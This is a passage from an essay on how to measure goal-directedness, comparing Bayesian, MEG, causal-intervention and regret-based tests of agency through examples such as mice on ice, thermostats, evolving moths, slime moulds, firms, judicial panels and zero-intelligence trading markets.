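Short records give poor estimates of the gain. Suppose the gain on individual steps has a standard deviation of 0.5 nats, which is about right for a mouse that steps toward the cheese 80% of the time. The average over 20 steps then has a standard error of 0.11, about twice the 0.05 gain we are trying to measure. If the steps are independent, the evidence will favour the wrong description about a third of the time after 20 steps, 8% of the time after 200, and a few times in a million after 2,000.

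The average can also change as the descriptions learn. For the system that always moves right, the agent description gains 0.19 nats per step over the first ten moves, 0.06 over the first hundred and 0.01 over the first thousand, while the posterior rises from 0.87 to 0.99998. The gain per step shrinks because the agent description only learns the system's behavior faster, and both descriptions eventually predict it almost perfectly. An observer should therefore measure the gain late in the record, after both descriptions' predictions have stabilized.

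Like the posterior, the gain only compares two descriptions, so a positive gain doesn't show that either is any good. *Bayesian inference for psychology. Part I* compares the hypothesis that an event has a particular probability with the hypothesis that its probability is lower, with every lower value equally credible. If the event happens n times in a row, the evidence favors the first hypothesis by n + 1 to 1, whatever the particular probability was. If that probability was 0.1, a hundred successes in a row favor it by 101 to 1, a gain of 0.046 nats per step, even though 0.1 is a terrible estimate for an event that happened every time.

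The gain also depends on the rival description. If a mouse never misses the cheese, describing it as having a goal predicts its behavior no better than the device rule "step toward the cheese". The gain therefore measures how much a goal adds to our predictions, and only indirectly how strongly the mouse pursues it. MEG avoids this problem by always using random choice as the rival, and dividing MEG by the number of decisions makes tasks of different lengths easier to compare. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that no such score measures goal-directedness objectively, because it indicates only how well a formal model fits the system. As with the choice of frame, though, how well a given model fits is a matter of fact.

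### Grading the causal test

In theory, the causal test gives a yes or no. Kenton and colleagues' algorithm adds an arrow to the mouse's policy if the policy differs at all between two settings, so a change from stepping right 70% of the time to 69.9% counts as much as a complete reversal.

With finite data this rule is useless, because two samples from an unchanged mouse will almost never match exactly. Suppose the mouse steps right in 70 of 100 trials before a change in the ice and 62 of 100 after it. The difference is 1.2 standard errors, so it could easily be chance. With 10,000 trials on each floor and the same percentages, it would be 12 standard errors. A threshold for statistical significance therefore again measures confidence that the behavior changed, since with enough data even a trivial change will pass it. The threshold also produces spurious arrows. The icy-floor example has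 23 possible arrows that should be absent, so with a 5% error rate for each, the experimenter should expect about one to appear.

One alternative is to measure how well the system adapts. MacDermott and colleagues suggest looking at how quickly and effectively it responds to different interventions, and which ones it responds to appropriately. They mention worst-case *regret* as a measure of performance, which is the largest gap in any situation between how well the system does and the best it could have done.

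Suppose stepping right is better at first, and the experimenter then tries moving the cheese so that it is usually on the left, reversing the ice, and doing both. Stepping left is better after either change alone, but stepping right is better again after both. In every case the better step finds the cheese with probability 0.70 and the worse one with probability 0.30.

| Mouse | Largest change in its probability of stepping right | Responds when a new step is needed | Worst-case regret |
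|---|---|---|---|
| Always takes the better step | 1.0 | 2 times out of 2 | 0 |
| Takes the better step 60% of the time | 0.2 | 2 times out of 2 | 0.16 |
| Notices the cheese but not the ice | 1.0 | 1 time out of 2 | 0.40 |
| Always steps right | 0 | 0 times out of 2 | 0.40 |

The three measures rank the mice differently. The size of the change is easiest to use because it requires no guess about the goal, but it also counts a mouse that veers left because its feet are cold. The share of interventions answered comes closest to measuring how many situations a system copes with, but it depends on which interventions the experimenter chooses.

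Regret depends on whether a response helps, so it requires a utility function. It also needs a baseline, because a mouse that flips a coin has a worst-case regret of only 0.20 without adapting to anything. No fixed policy can do better, since stepping right more often reduces the regret when right is best and increases it when left is best. A mouse with a worst-case regret below 0.20 must therefore be adapting. The hesitant mouse in the second row falls below 0.20, but the one that notices only the cheese does not, even though it also adapts, so a worst-case regret of 0.20 or more doesn't rule out adaptation.

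Speed of adaptation is harder to grade because it depends on the timescale. MacDermott and colleagues cite Dennett's distinction between creatures that adapt by evolution, by experience, by planning and by learning from others. In the discussion under Kenton and colleagues' post, Roman Leventov objected that a reflective agent can change its policy after a single event. An experiment that assumes policies stay fixed within each trial would miss such a change, even though it is the fastest kind of adaptation.

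### The case for a sharp line

A rock's response to a wider pipe stays at zero however long we wait. A firm that adjusts its prices slowly differs in degree from one that adjusts them quickly, but the rock seems to differ from both in kind.

Kagan, Earp and colleagues draw a similar line inside the system, in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*. If I is the input at time t and R the output, their three classes are

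Class I: R(t) = α(t) × I(t) + noise

Class II: R(t) = T[I(t)] + noise

Class III: R(t) = T_t[I(t)] + noise, where T_(t+1) = G(T_t, R(t))

In Class I, the factor α may drift, but not in response to the input. In Class II, the fixed rule T can transform the input more thoroughly and draw on a memory. In Class III, a further rule G revises T after every output. Kagan and colleagues consider Class III necessary for agency but not sufficient.

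Three simulated devices illustrate the classes: a simple switch; a memristor, which is an electrical component whose resistance depends on the voltages it has received; and a memristor that also adjusts its own sensitivity and baseline according to slow averages of its recent activity. On a plot of output against input for a regular wave, the switch traced two straight lines, the ordinary memristor repeated the same loop, and the self-adjusting memristor traced a loop that gradually shifted. The self-adjusting memristor's sensitivity also rose as the input wave got faster, and its timing drifted steadily.

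The drift can be measured, which is an advantage, but the boundary is still not sharp in practice. Two constants in the simulation set how fast the third device adjusts itself. If both are zero, the device is an ordinary memristor, and if they are tiny, it belongs to Class III but no experiment of reasonable length would reveal this. Kagan and colleagues say they don't try to quantify adaptivity precisely.

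The condition is also easy to meet. A door latch that wears a little each time it catches meets it, because its past behaviour changes its rule. But a chess program with fixed rules fails it, so anyone who accepts the condition must deny agency to the kind of system Dennett used to explain the intentional stance.

### The case for a continuum

MacDermott and colleagues call the causal test "essentialist" and their own measure "gradualist". They argue that a continuous score suits Dennett's view better, because a goal can be more or less useful for predicting a system. Their informal ranking puts a human above a fish and a fish above a thermostat. AlphaGo is harder to rank because, in their view, it pursues its goal more coherently than a human does but has far fewer options to choose from. Agency may therefore come in degrees that don't fit on a single scale.

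A continuous score could still separate agents from mechanisms at zero. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) treats goal-directedness as a matter of degree but defines a goal-directed agent as one that prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal. A mouse that steps toward the cheese 50.1% of the time might qualify. A true score of zero is also hard to recognise in finite data. Over 100 trials, a mouse that chooses its direction by flipping a fair coin will get an average MEG estimate of about 0.005 nats per decision, because chance will nearly always make it seem to slightly prefer or avoid the cheese.

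Some researchers set a minimum for agency and recognize degrees above it. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) has six levels of goal complexity, from level 0, for systems that have no goal and are not agents, to level 5, for systems that can generate their own goals. Because the levels measure only how complex the goals are, a system that relentlessly pursues a very simple goal could still rank low. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) requires five elements, including a standing intention and the ability to revise it after feedback, and calls this minimum "a floor, not a score". But it accepts elements that are only partly present, so someone must still decide how much of each is enough.

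### What a natural break would look like

A score can be continuous even when the actual systems it measures fall into two groups, with few in between. Psychologists detect such groups with methods such as *taxometric analysis*, which tests whether a hidden trait is a category or a continuum. *Illustration of Step-Wise Latent Class Modeling With Covariates and Taxometric Analysis* traces this method to Paul Meehl and his co-workers.

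To apply one of its procedures to agency, a researcher could measure many systems in two ways, for example by MEG per decision and by the share of interventions they respond to. The researcher would rank the systems by MEG, cut the ranking at some point, and subtract the average share below the cut from the average share above it, then repeat this for every possible cut.

Suppose we rank 100 systems, with 50 non-agents below 50 agents, then cut the ranking in two and subtract the average share of interventions that the lower systems respond to from the average for the upper ones. If non-agents respond to 10% on average and agents to 70%, the difference is 33 percentage points when the cut is after the tenth system, 60 after the fiftieth and 33 again after the ninetieth, so it peaks at the boundary between the groups. If the share instead rises evenly from 10% to 70% along the ranking, the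 difference is about 30 points wherever we cut. Real data are messier, so researchers plot the difference at each cut and compare the curve with curves from simulated data of both kinds, as *Minimization of Childhood Maltreatment Is Common and Consequential* did.

A peak could still be misleading. Someone who tested 50 rocks and 50 chess programs would find two groups because of how they chose the sample. The measurement can also create a gap. In the CliffWorld experiment, MEG for the best goal found fell from 1.0 to 0.10 when the share of random actions rose from 60% to 70%, and then hardly changed. The policies varied smoothly, so the sudden drop probably came from the search over goals.

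There is some reason to expect a sharp break between systems that adapt and systems that don't, because adapting takes time. Suppose a mouse makes 100 trips in its life. A mouse that always steps right finds cheese on 70% of trips in ordinary surroundings and 30% in reversed ones. A mouse that adapts spends its first 20 trips exploring, with a 50% success rate, and then succeeds 70% of the time in either setting. The adapting mouse finds more cheese on average only if ordinary surroundings are less than 90% likely. If these are the only two options, the better one switches abruptly at 90%, even though the probability of ordinary surroundings can vary smoothly. *Learning Not to Learn* (2020) found something similar in artificial networks trained on many related tasks. Training could produce either a network that adapted or one that applied the same fixed behaviour everywhere, depending on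 the range of environments and how long the best strategy took to learn.

The experiments of Orseau and colleagues and of MacDermott and colleagues each covered fewer than twenty paths or policies, far too few to show whether there is a break between agents and mechanisms. If there isn't one, we can still draw a line where it is useful. *Dimensional Latent Structure of Callous-Unemotional Traits in German Adolescents* makes the same point about psychiatric diagnoses, where the cut-off for a continuous trait has to come from criteria outside the diagnosis itself. For agency, the criterion might be how much worse our predictions become, or how much harm we risk, if we ignore a system's goal.

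## Thermostats and natural selection

Dennett described the thermostat as the simplest artefact that can sustain the intentional stance, and Orseau and colleagues place it on a "knife edge" between agent and device. Natural selection is also hard to classify, because it produces very sophisticated designs but it is unclear what, if anything, chooses them.

### A rule and a goal of similar length

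Consider a thermostat that compares the room with its setting, reads "cold" or "warm", and switches a heater on or off. The rule "on when cold, off when warm" and the goal "keep the room near the setting" predict the same outputs, so watching the thermostat cannot change the odds between them. If these are the only two descriptions and shorter ones get higher priors, as in the ideal version of the Bayesian test, then

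odds in favour of an agent = 2^(bits in the rule − bits in the goal)

Equal lengths give even odds. If the goal is three bits shorter, the odds are 8 to 1 in favour of an agent, and if it is three bits longer, 8 to 1 against. Storing one typed character takes more than three bits, and a different programming language could easily shift the lengths by that much.

The comparison also slightly favours the goal description. Deriving "switch on when cold" from "keep the room near the setting" requires knowing that the heater warms the room. In their maze, Orseau and colleagues gave the agent description this kind of knowledge without counting its length. An observer who did count it would lean towards calling the thermostat a device.

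### A heater that cools

Kenton and colleagues imagine altering the heater so that it cools the room. The installed thermostat still switches the heater on when the room is cold, so the room gets colder and the heater stays on. The thermostat fails the causal test because it doesn't adapt. Designers who knew about the change would have wired it the other way round, so the thermostat and its design process, taken as one system, pass.

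A controller can also pass the test without its designers. In the 1940s W. Ross Ashby built the homeostat, a machine of four linked units, each with a moving needle. When a needle strayed too far, a switch kept changing that unit's connections at random until the needle settled. If Ashby reversed a connection, the machine could find new settings that worked. A thermostat built this way would eventually regulate the temperature even if its heater began cooling the room.

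The reversal barely changes the thermostat's MEG score. Suppose the utility is 1 whenever the room moves towards the setting and 0 otherwise. The ordinary thermostat always makes the better of two choices and scores the maximum, 0.69 nats per reading. With the altered heater, it always makes the worse choice but still scores 0.69, because MacDermott and colleagues score reliable failure as highly as reliable success. Their signed variant would give the thermostat with the altered heater −0.69.

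This change makes no difference under the consistency approach. As Virgo and colleagues define it, an interpretation depends only on how the machine's internal states change, and these still change in the same way. We can say that the thermostat wants the room near the setting and wrongly believes that the heater warms it, or equally well that the thermostat knows the heater cools and wants the room as far from the setting as possible.

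The later theorem about regulators does take the room into account. Virgo and colleagues give the example of a thermostat that should keep a room between 19 and 25 °C. Suppose it switches the heater on at 20 and off at 24, and the room gains a degree a minute with the heater on and loses one with it off. At the start of any minute, the room is between 20 and 23 if the heater is on and between 21 and 24 if it is off. We can interpret "on" as the belief that the room is in the first range and "off" as the belief that it is in the second. The theorem allows a system to forget details, so the thermostat can hold one of these beliefs even if it has just measured exactly 21. Its beliefs change with what it senses, unlike those of a doorstop, which Virgo and colleagues use as an example of a system with only a trivial model.

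If the heater cools the room, the temperature soon leaves the acceptable range, and the thermostat no longer regulates it. But the theorem also applies to imaginary environments, so we can still interpret the thermostat as having beliefs about an ordinary heated room that it isn't in.

Ruffini (2025), in *The Algorithmic Regulator*, measures regulation by how much simpler it makes the record of what happens:

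gap = K(record without the regulator) − K(record with it)

where K is the length of the shortest program that prints the record. If temperature readings vary independently in a bell curve, reducing their standard deviation from 4 °C to 0.5 °C saves three bits per reading. A simple on/off thermostat qualifies as a regulator by this measure, even though the temperature keeps cycling and never settles at the setting. Ruffini argues that a large gap makes it very likely that the regulator carries information about its world, and that we can describe such a regulator as if it had a model, an objective and a policy.

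The policy adds little to the test, since every deterministic regulator has one, as Ruffini acknowledges. The objective is a bigger problem, because the measure favors a predictable temperature even when it is far from the setting. If the altered heater cooled strongly enough to hold the thermometer at its lowest reading, the record would be a single repeated number, which is even more compressible than the slight rise and fall recorded with a working thermostat.

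### Broken thermostats and wider boundaries

Suppose we compare a thermostat that is stuck on with a working one over ten readings, five cold and five warm. The table shows the posterior probability that each one is an agent, calculated using Orseau and colleagues' formulas and a separate device rule for each reading.

| Goals the observer considers | Working | Stuck on |
|---|---|---|
| Near the setting; far from the setting | 0.77 | 0.01 |
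| These two, plus as warm as possible; as cold as possible | 0.62 | 0.62 |

With the longer list, the two thermostats are equally good candidates, because leaving the heater on perfectly fits the goal of making the room warm. Abel and colleagues make the same point about a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 °C, since its behaviour fits the goal of setting the room to 20 °C.

The stuck thermostat's MEG score depends on the house. If the heater is too weak to reach the setting in winter, leaving it on is always right, and the score for staying near the setting is 0.69. If the heater is powerful, the room overheats, leaving it on is always wrong, and the score is again 0.69. The score drops to zero only if the weather makes "on" right half the time. The causal test gives a more sensible result here, since a stuck thermostat responds to nothing.

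The result also depends on where the system's boundary is drawn. If the boundary includes the heater, making the heater cool damages the system instead of changing its surroundings. The experimenter has to change the room instead, perhaps by opening a window. The heater will run longer, but the rule "on when cold" stays the same, so the thermostat and heater together still fail the causal test. If the boundary also includes the person who lives there, the system passes, because that person will notice the cold and get the wiring changed.

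### Selection on moths

Suppose birds hunt moths on sooty trees, where dark moths are harder to see. Each moth inherits its colour from a single parent, and dark moths leave 1.1 offspring for every 1 that light moths leave. The odds that a moth is dark are then multiplied by 1.1 in each generation:

odds after n generations = starting odds × 1.1ⁿ

| Generation | Share of dark moths | MEG per moth, for leaving offspring |
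|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.64 |
| 50 | 54% | 0.004 |
| 100 | 99.3% | 0.65 |

If an experimenter then cleans the trees, giving light moths the same advantage dark moths had, the share of dark moths falls back to 54% after 50 generations and to 1% after 100. The lineage has responded to a change in how colour affects survival, so it seems to pass the causal test. An experimenter who waited only ten generations after the soot arrived would have seen the share of dark moths rise from 1% to 2.6%, and might have missed the response.

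MEG gives an odd result because it scores the current mix of colours, not the process that changes it. The score starts high because nearly all the moths have the wrong colour, falls almost to zero when the colours are evenly mixed, and then rises again, even though selection works in the same way throughout.

In the causal model, the decision is a moth's colour, the policy is the share of each colour in the population, and each round is one generation. The utility is the number of offspring rather than survival. We can show this by cutting the link between the two. If a breeder collects the same number of eggs from every moth before the birds arrive, the birds no longer affect the mix of colours. If the breeder instead keeps more eggs from light moths, the population becomes lighter, whatever the birds prefer. Survival matters only because it helps moths leave offspring, just as the mouse's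 position on the ice mattered only because it helped the mouse get cheese.

Kenton and colleagues' assumption about how agents break ties fits natural selection poorly. When colour doesn't affect the number of offspring, a large population keeps whatever mix of colours it already has, while the mix in a small population drifts at random. With a large population, the experimenter can avoid this problem by starting every trial with the same mix.

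### When selection makes things worse, or gets stuck

Fitness often depends on what others are doing. *A Taxonomy of Agents From The Intentional Stance* (Hallgren, 2026) describes how some bacteria protect their neighbours from antibiotics but lower their own fitness by doing so, while others benefit without contributing. Suppose the protection comes from an enzyme that spreads evenly through a flask. If a fraction p of the cells make the enzyme, each of them leaves 0.9 + p offspring and each of the others leaves 1 + p.

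A flask full of producers averages 1.9 offspring per cell. But non-producers always leave 0.1 more offspring than producers, so once a few appear they take over, and the average falls to 1.0. If the population is the agent and its utility is average offspring, this is the worst possible response. If each lineage is an agent whose utility is its own number of offspring, not making the enzyme is the best response to any mix of neighbours. The lineages would also respond if the consequences changed. If each cell's enzyme protected only that cell, producers would leave 1.9 offspring and non-producers 1.0, so producers would take over. Selection can therefore pass the causal test here, but only if the lineages are the agents.

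Sometimes natural selection produces no final policy to measure. Male side-blotched lizards come in three throat colours, each of which tends to do well against one of the others and badly against the third, so the most common colour keeps changing. Kenton and colleagues' experimenter waits until the policy has stopped changing, which might never happen with these lizards.

A population can also be trapped on a local peak, where every small change is harmful although a larger one would help. Suppose two mutations together would increase a bacterium's offspring by 20%, but either one alone reduces them by 5%. If each mutation occurs once per million births, about 4 births in 100 billion will produce the double mutant. One would appear about every 25,000 generations in a population of a million, and every two or three generations in a population of ten billion. An agent that always made the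 best response would make the change in both cases.

A population that is trapped in one experiment can still count as an agent if it responds in others. But selection often fails to produce the best responses that Kenton and colleagues' theorem assumes.

### Organisms as agents and evolution as an agent

The moth example treats a lineage as the agent. Biologists more often treat the individual organism as one, and say that a bird sings to attract a mate. In his 2018 book *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, the philosopher Samir Okasha distinguishes this from treating natural selection itself as an agent, a "Mother Nature" who chooses among traits. He thinks treating an organism as an agent can be justified if its traits work together towards a single goal. They don't always do so, for example when a gene gets into more than half of an animal's sperm while making the animal less fertile. Okasha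 is more doubtful about Mother Nature, and the enzyme example supports him, since it is hard to name a goal that natural selection is pursuing when the average number of offspring falls.

The biologist Alan Grafen has tried to put the first idea on a mathematical footing. He starts from the Price equation, which in a simple case like the moths says that

change in a trait's share = covariance of the trait with offspring / average offspring

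When half the moths are dark, this is 0.025 / 1.05, or about 0.024, so the next generation is 52.4% dark. Grafen then describes each organism as if it were choosing from a set of possible traits to maximise its fitness, and proves links between the two descriptions. Roughly, every organism has the best possible trait if and only if selection is not expected to change any gene's frequency and no possible mutant would spread.

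These links don't show that a population will ever reach such a state. The philosopher Jonathan Birch argued in 2016 that they fail to establish a biologically significant principle of maximisation, and that looking for principles that hold under particular conditions would be more promising. Sickle-cell disease illustrates the difficulty. One copy of the sickle-cell gene protects against malaria, but two copies cause serious illness. If people with no copies have 90% of the fitness of people with one, and those with two have 20%, selection holds the gene at a frequency of about 11%. Only about 20% of people are then born with the best combination, because sexual reproduction keeps breaking it up.

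Other critics object to describing organisms as if they were agents, for opposite reasons. Peter Godfrey-Smith suspects that the description appeals to us because stories about plans and purposes come so naturally, and that it can mislead even biologists. Heider and Simmel's students, who saw fights and romances among cardboard shapes, are some evidence for his explanation of its appeal. Denis Walsh thinks that organisms really are agents, because we can observe them adjusting to their circumstances, and that their agency doesn't depend on how selection shaped them.

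### One life and many generations

Judging Walsh's claim requires distinguishing what an organism does during its life from what its lineage does. The bacterium *E. coli* swims towards aspartate, a nutrient. If an experimenter moves the aspartate, the bacterium changes direction, but it is following the same policy with a new input. Suppose the experimenter instead adds a poison wherever there is aspartate, so that bacteria that swim towards it leave half as many offspring. An individual will keep swimming towards it, and so fails the causal test. The lineage passes. If one cell in a million has a mutation that makes it ignore aspartate, the odds in favour of these mutants will double every generation, and they will make up about half the population after 20 generations, which takes less than seven hours at 20 minutes per generation.

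A slime mould is a harder case. This single-celled organism spreads through a maze and then withdraws from all but the shortest route between two pieces of food. If researchers cut that route, it soon finds the next best. Hallgren describes how a developmental biologist might call this goal-directed while a cognitive scientist denied that it was agency at all. He also gives a control-theory model, in which the density ρ of each tube segment changes according to

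dρᵢ/dt = α(target − ρᵢ) + β × sum over neighbouring segments of (ρⱼ − ρᵢ)

Hallgren says that this model predicts convergence on the best path, but the equation alone does not predict that. If every segment has the same target, every segment ends up with the same density, and the long route remains alongside the short one. The preference for short routes has to come from whatever sets the targets.

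A slime mould adapts within a single life if we call its route its policy, but perhaps not if we call the rule for growing and shrinking tubes its policy, because cutting a route may change only the rule's inputs. Learning would be better evidence that the rule can change. In 2016 Romain Boisseau and colleagues reported that slime moulds hesitated to cross a bridge treated with quinine or caffeine, which were unpleasant but harmless at the doses used, and that the hesitation disappeared after several days of crossings. The loss of hesitation could be a response to repetition alone. To test whether consequences matter, an experimenter could make one of the two substances a reliable sign of harm and see whether the slime moulds went on avoiding only that one.

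## Markets and corporations

Kenton and colleagues introduce their definition of an agent with the example of a firm that sets its price to maximise profit. Suppose each item costs the firm 6 to make, and a 1% rise in price loses it 3% of its sales. The most profitable price is then 6 × 3 / (3 − 1), or 9. If customers become more sensitive to price, so that the same rise loses 4% of sales, the best price falls to 6 × 4 / (4 − 1), or 8. A firm that learns of the change and lowers its price from 9 to 8 passes the causal test. But somebody inside the firm must have read the sales figures and changed the price, so the agent that passed the test may be a manager rather than the firm.

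### The firm or its managers

Whether the agent is the firm or its manager depends on the variables in the model. If the model contains only the price, sales and profit, the algorithms label the price a decision and profit a utility, and "the firm" is a natural name for the agent. The model can also include the manager's bonus, which is a share of the profit. To test whether profit matters for its own sake, the experimenter pays the manager a fixed bonus instead. If the price now stays at 9, the manager cared about profit only because of the bonus, so the bonus is the utility and the manager is the agent. If the price still moves to 8, the algorithms still label profit a utility.

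The bonus benefits the owners only by changing how the manager sets prices, so the algorithms would fail to identify the owners as agents, as they did with the warehouse owner who inspects a careless worker.

Asking what would happen if the manager left can help us decide whether to include the manager in the model. If the owners would dismiss any successor who failed to move the price to 8, we can predict the price without knowing who is in charge, and the model with only the firm is good enough. But if one successor would cut the price and another wouldn't, we need to know about the manager in charge.

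### Three judges

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit have a different argument for treating some groups as agents, and it starts from majority voting. Three judges have to decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract (R). They all accept that he is liable if and only if he did a certain thing (P) and had a contractual obligation not to do it (Q).

| | Did it (P) | Was obliged not to (Q) | Liable (R) |
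|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's judgements are inconsistent even though each judge's are consistent. List reports Pettit's argument that any group can face this dilemma when it forms judgements on connected questions. List and Pettit also proved that the problem extends beyond majority voting. No procedure can guarantee complete and consistent judgements if it treats all members alike and settles every question by the same rule, using only the members' answers to that question.

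To stay consistent, the court therefore has to overrule a majority on some question. It can vote on P and Q and derive the verdict, in which case the defendant is liable although two of the three judges think he isn't. Or it can vote on the verdict alone and give up at least one of the majority's findings on P and Q. List and Pettit conclude that a consistent group has attitudes we can't derive from its members' attitudes one issue at a time, and that we should treat such a group as an agent in its own right.

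Individualists reply that we can still derive the verdict from all the votes and the court's procedure. *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* reports an empirical test of the dilemma and concludes that it bears on how to design institutions and not on what groups are.

Another objection is that members can vote strategically. Suppose the court votes on P and Q, and Judge 2 wants the defendant acquitted. Judge 2 can vote "no" on P, and the court will find that the defendant didn't do it, though only Judge 3 believes this. An observer who took this finding as the court's own view of the evidence might predict its next decision badly. I think this is the better objection, because we would miss strategic voting if we treated the court as one agent.

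The test that looks for beliefs in internal states gives a more specific answer, because its result depends on how a group combines its members' opinions. Suppose two forecasters give a claim probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and their committee reports the average, 0.5. They then see evidence that is nine times as likely if the claim is true. By Bayes' rule their probabilities rise to 0.988 and 0.5, so the committee now reports 0.74. A single reasoner who started at 0.5 would have reached 0.9, so we can't consistently interpret the committee's average as its belief. If the committee instead multiplies the members' odds and takes the square root, its odds go from 1 to 9, as Bayes' rule requires.

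### Prices that nobody sets

Most markets have no manager and no voting procedure. When frost ruins a coffee harvest, the price rises and people drink less coffee, though nobody decided that they should. Kirman (1992), in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, points out that if every participant takes prices as given, economic theory doesn't specify who changes them.

In *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, Gode and Sunder (1993) replaced human traders with programs that made random offers, to test whether orderly prices depend on traders who try hard to make money. Sunder (2023), in *The importance of structural rationality*, traces the idea to a course on program trading. His students had to write trading programs and wanted one of his to compete against, so he and Gode wrote a one-line strategy.

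*Zero intelligence in economics and finance* (Ladley, 2012) describes an experiment that compared trading programs with graduate business students in the same markets. Each market had 12 traders, divided into buyers and sellers. A buyer earned the difference between a unit's private value and the price paid, and a seller earned the difference between the price and a private cost. Anyone could make an offer at any time, and a trade took place whenever a buyer's bid met a seller's asking price. The programs drew whole-number prices between 1 and 200, all equally likely. One version could offer any of these prices, and the other could not make an offer that would lose it money.

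The table shows efficiency, the percentage of possible gains from trade that the traders achieved, as reproduced in *An Investigation Report on Auction Mechanism Design* (2009).

| Traders | Market 1 | Market 2 | Market 3 | Market 4 | Market 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random programs | 90.0 | 90.0 | 76.7 | 48.8 | 86.0 |
| Random programs that avoid losses | 99.9 | 99.2 | 99.0 | 98.2 | 97.1 |
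| Students | 99.7 | 99.1 | 100.0 | 99.1 | 90.2 |

The programs that avoided losses did about as well as the students, and clearly better in the fifth market. Sunder recalls that he and Gode spent months looking for a bug that would explain this.

Tubaro (2009), in *Is individual rationality essential to market price formation?*, uses a small market to explain the result. Five buyers value a unit at 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2, and five sellers have costs of 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1. The total gain is greatest, at 15, if the three buyers with the highest values trade with the three sellers with the lowest costs. Avoiding losses doesn't ensure the greatest gain. If the buyer at 10 trades with the seller at 9, the buyer at 8 with the seller at 7, and so on, nobody loses but the total gain is only 5.

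Random offers help because buyers can't bid more than their value. If one buyer draws a random bid between 0 and 10 and another between 0 and 2, the second outbids the first only one time in ten. The auction gives priority to the highest bid and the lowest asking price, so the traders with the most to gain usually trade first.

### How much intelligence is zero?

Gode and Sunder treated the ban on losses as a budget constraint that the market imposed. Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, object that a market can't impose it. An auctioneer can stop a buyer from bidding more money than she has, but doesn't know what the goods are worth to her. Refusing to trade at a loss is therefore part of the trader's behaviour. Tubaro likewise places these trading programs somewhere between maximising and having no intelligence.

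MEG supports the critics. The restricted program never bids more than it values a unit. If that value is 100, it avoids half of the 200 available prices and scores ln 2, or 0.69 nats per bid, for the goal of never risking a loss. The unrestricted program chooses uniformly at random from all 200 prices and scores zero.

The programs also produced less orderly prices than people did, despite trading efficiently. In Gjerstad and Shachat's comparison, the median standard deviation of prices within a trading period was 8.53 for the programs that avoided losses and 1.70 for people. Cliff and Bruten showed in *Zero is Not Enough* that the programs' average price can differ considerably from the theoretical equilibrium when supply and demand are asymmetric. The rules of the auction can allocate goods efficiently without much intelligence from the traders, but a stable price seems to require some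 learning.

### When total demand isn't rational

Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu showed in the 1970s that everyone's purchases together need not look like those of one rational consumer, even if every individual is perfectly rational.

Suppose Ann owns 20 apples and always eats two apples with each pear, while Ben owns 20 pears and always eats two pears with each apple. When an apple costs 2 and a pear costs 1, Ann can sell her apples for 40 and buy 16 apples and 8 pears. Ben has 20 to spend and buys 5 apples and 10 pears. Together they buy 21 apples and 18 pears for 60, when they could have bought 18 apples and 21 pears for 57. If the prices are swapped, they buy 18 apples and 21 pears for 60, although 21 apples and 18 pears would now cost only 57. A rational consumer would not reverse a choice like this. Ann and Ben's combined choice reverses because a higher apple price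 makes Ann richer, and Ann prefers to eat mostly apples.

Debreu's theorem concerns excess demand, which is what people want to consume minus what they already own. Total excess demand must change continuously with prices, depend only on relative prices, and have a value of zero, because people spend what they have. Kirman explains that rationality guarantees nothing else. For any function with these three properties, we can invent a population of rational consumers whose total excess demand matches it at all prices above some minimum, however small. Kirman and Karl-Josef Koch showed that this is possible even if everyone has the same tastes and almost the same income.

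Economists can treat a market as a single consumer under special assumptions, for instance that everyone has the same tastes and divides their spending in the same way whatever their income. Even then, Kirman warns, this imaginary consumer may prefer the first of two situations when every real person prefers the second. Total demand can also be orderly when individuals do no more than stay within their budgets, provided their tastes vary enough. Rational traders are therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a market that looks rational.

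### Can a market have a utility function?

Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* (2019) presents markets as a counterexample to the common argument that a system must act as if it had a utility function to avoid being exploited. Traders refuse deals that make them worse off, so an outsider can't keep extracting goods from them, but which deals they accept as a group depends on how wealth is distributed among them.

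Soares's *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* (2023) gives an example with two traders, Alice and Bob. We can represent Alice's utility as p² × m and Bob's as p × m², where p is the number of peppers the trader has and m is the number of mushrooms. Suppose the market holds 20 of each, and an outsider offers 10 peppers for 10 mushrooms. If Alice owns nearly everything, her utility would rise from about 8,000 to 9,000, so she accepts. If Bob owns nearly everything, his would fall from about 8,000 to 3,000, so he refuses. The market's total holdings are the same in both cases, so no utility function of those totals can explain both answers.

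Soares replies that the utility function should take account of who owns what. In the dialogue, Wentworth responds that the market would still pass up certain gains. Suppose one offer would take 1 pepper from Alice and give Bob 2 mushrooms, and another would give Alice 3 peppers and take 2 mushrooms from Bob. Alice blocks the first and Bob blocks the second, though accepting both would leave Alice 2 peppers better off and Bob no worse off. Soares answers that sensible traders would accept both offers and have Alice give Bob one of the peppers.

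Wentworth came to agree with this view. *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) argues that traders who can make binding contracts have an incentive to agree on terms that make them act like a single utility maximiser. The argument is informal and may fail if the traders disagree about which offers they will receive. It also suggests that companies should resemble single agents more closely than markets do, because employees have agreed to follow a common plan in return for wages and strangers on an exchange have not.

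### Twelve agents, one or none

The causal test should find twelve agents among the students in Gode and Sunder's experiment if each trader's offers and profits are separate variables. If the observer merges all the offers into one variable and all the profits into another, the test finds a single agent whose utility is the total gain from trade. The students would change their offers if their values and costs changed, and the goods would go to the buyers who now valued them most.

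The programs that avoid losses would also change their offers, but not because of what those offers would achieve. If the experimenter handed out the goods by lottery, regardless of the offers, students who knew this would have no reason to bid more when a unit became more valuable to them. The programs would still draw their bids from a wider range, so they fail the causal test both individually and as a market.

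MEG does not distinguish the two markets if the goal is the total gain, because both achieve it about equally well. Comparing agent and device descriptions does distinguish them, because no goal could predict the programs' offers better than their one line of code, which already gives the correct probability of every offer.

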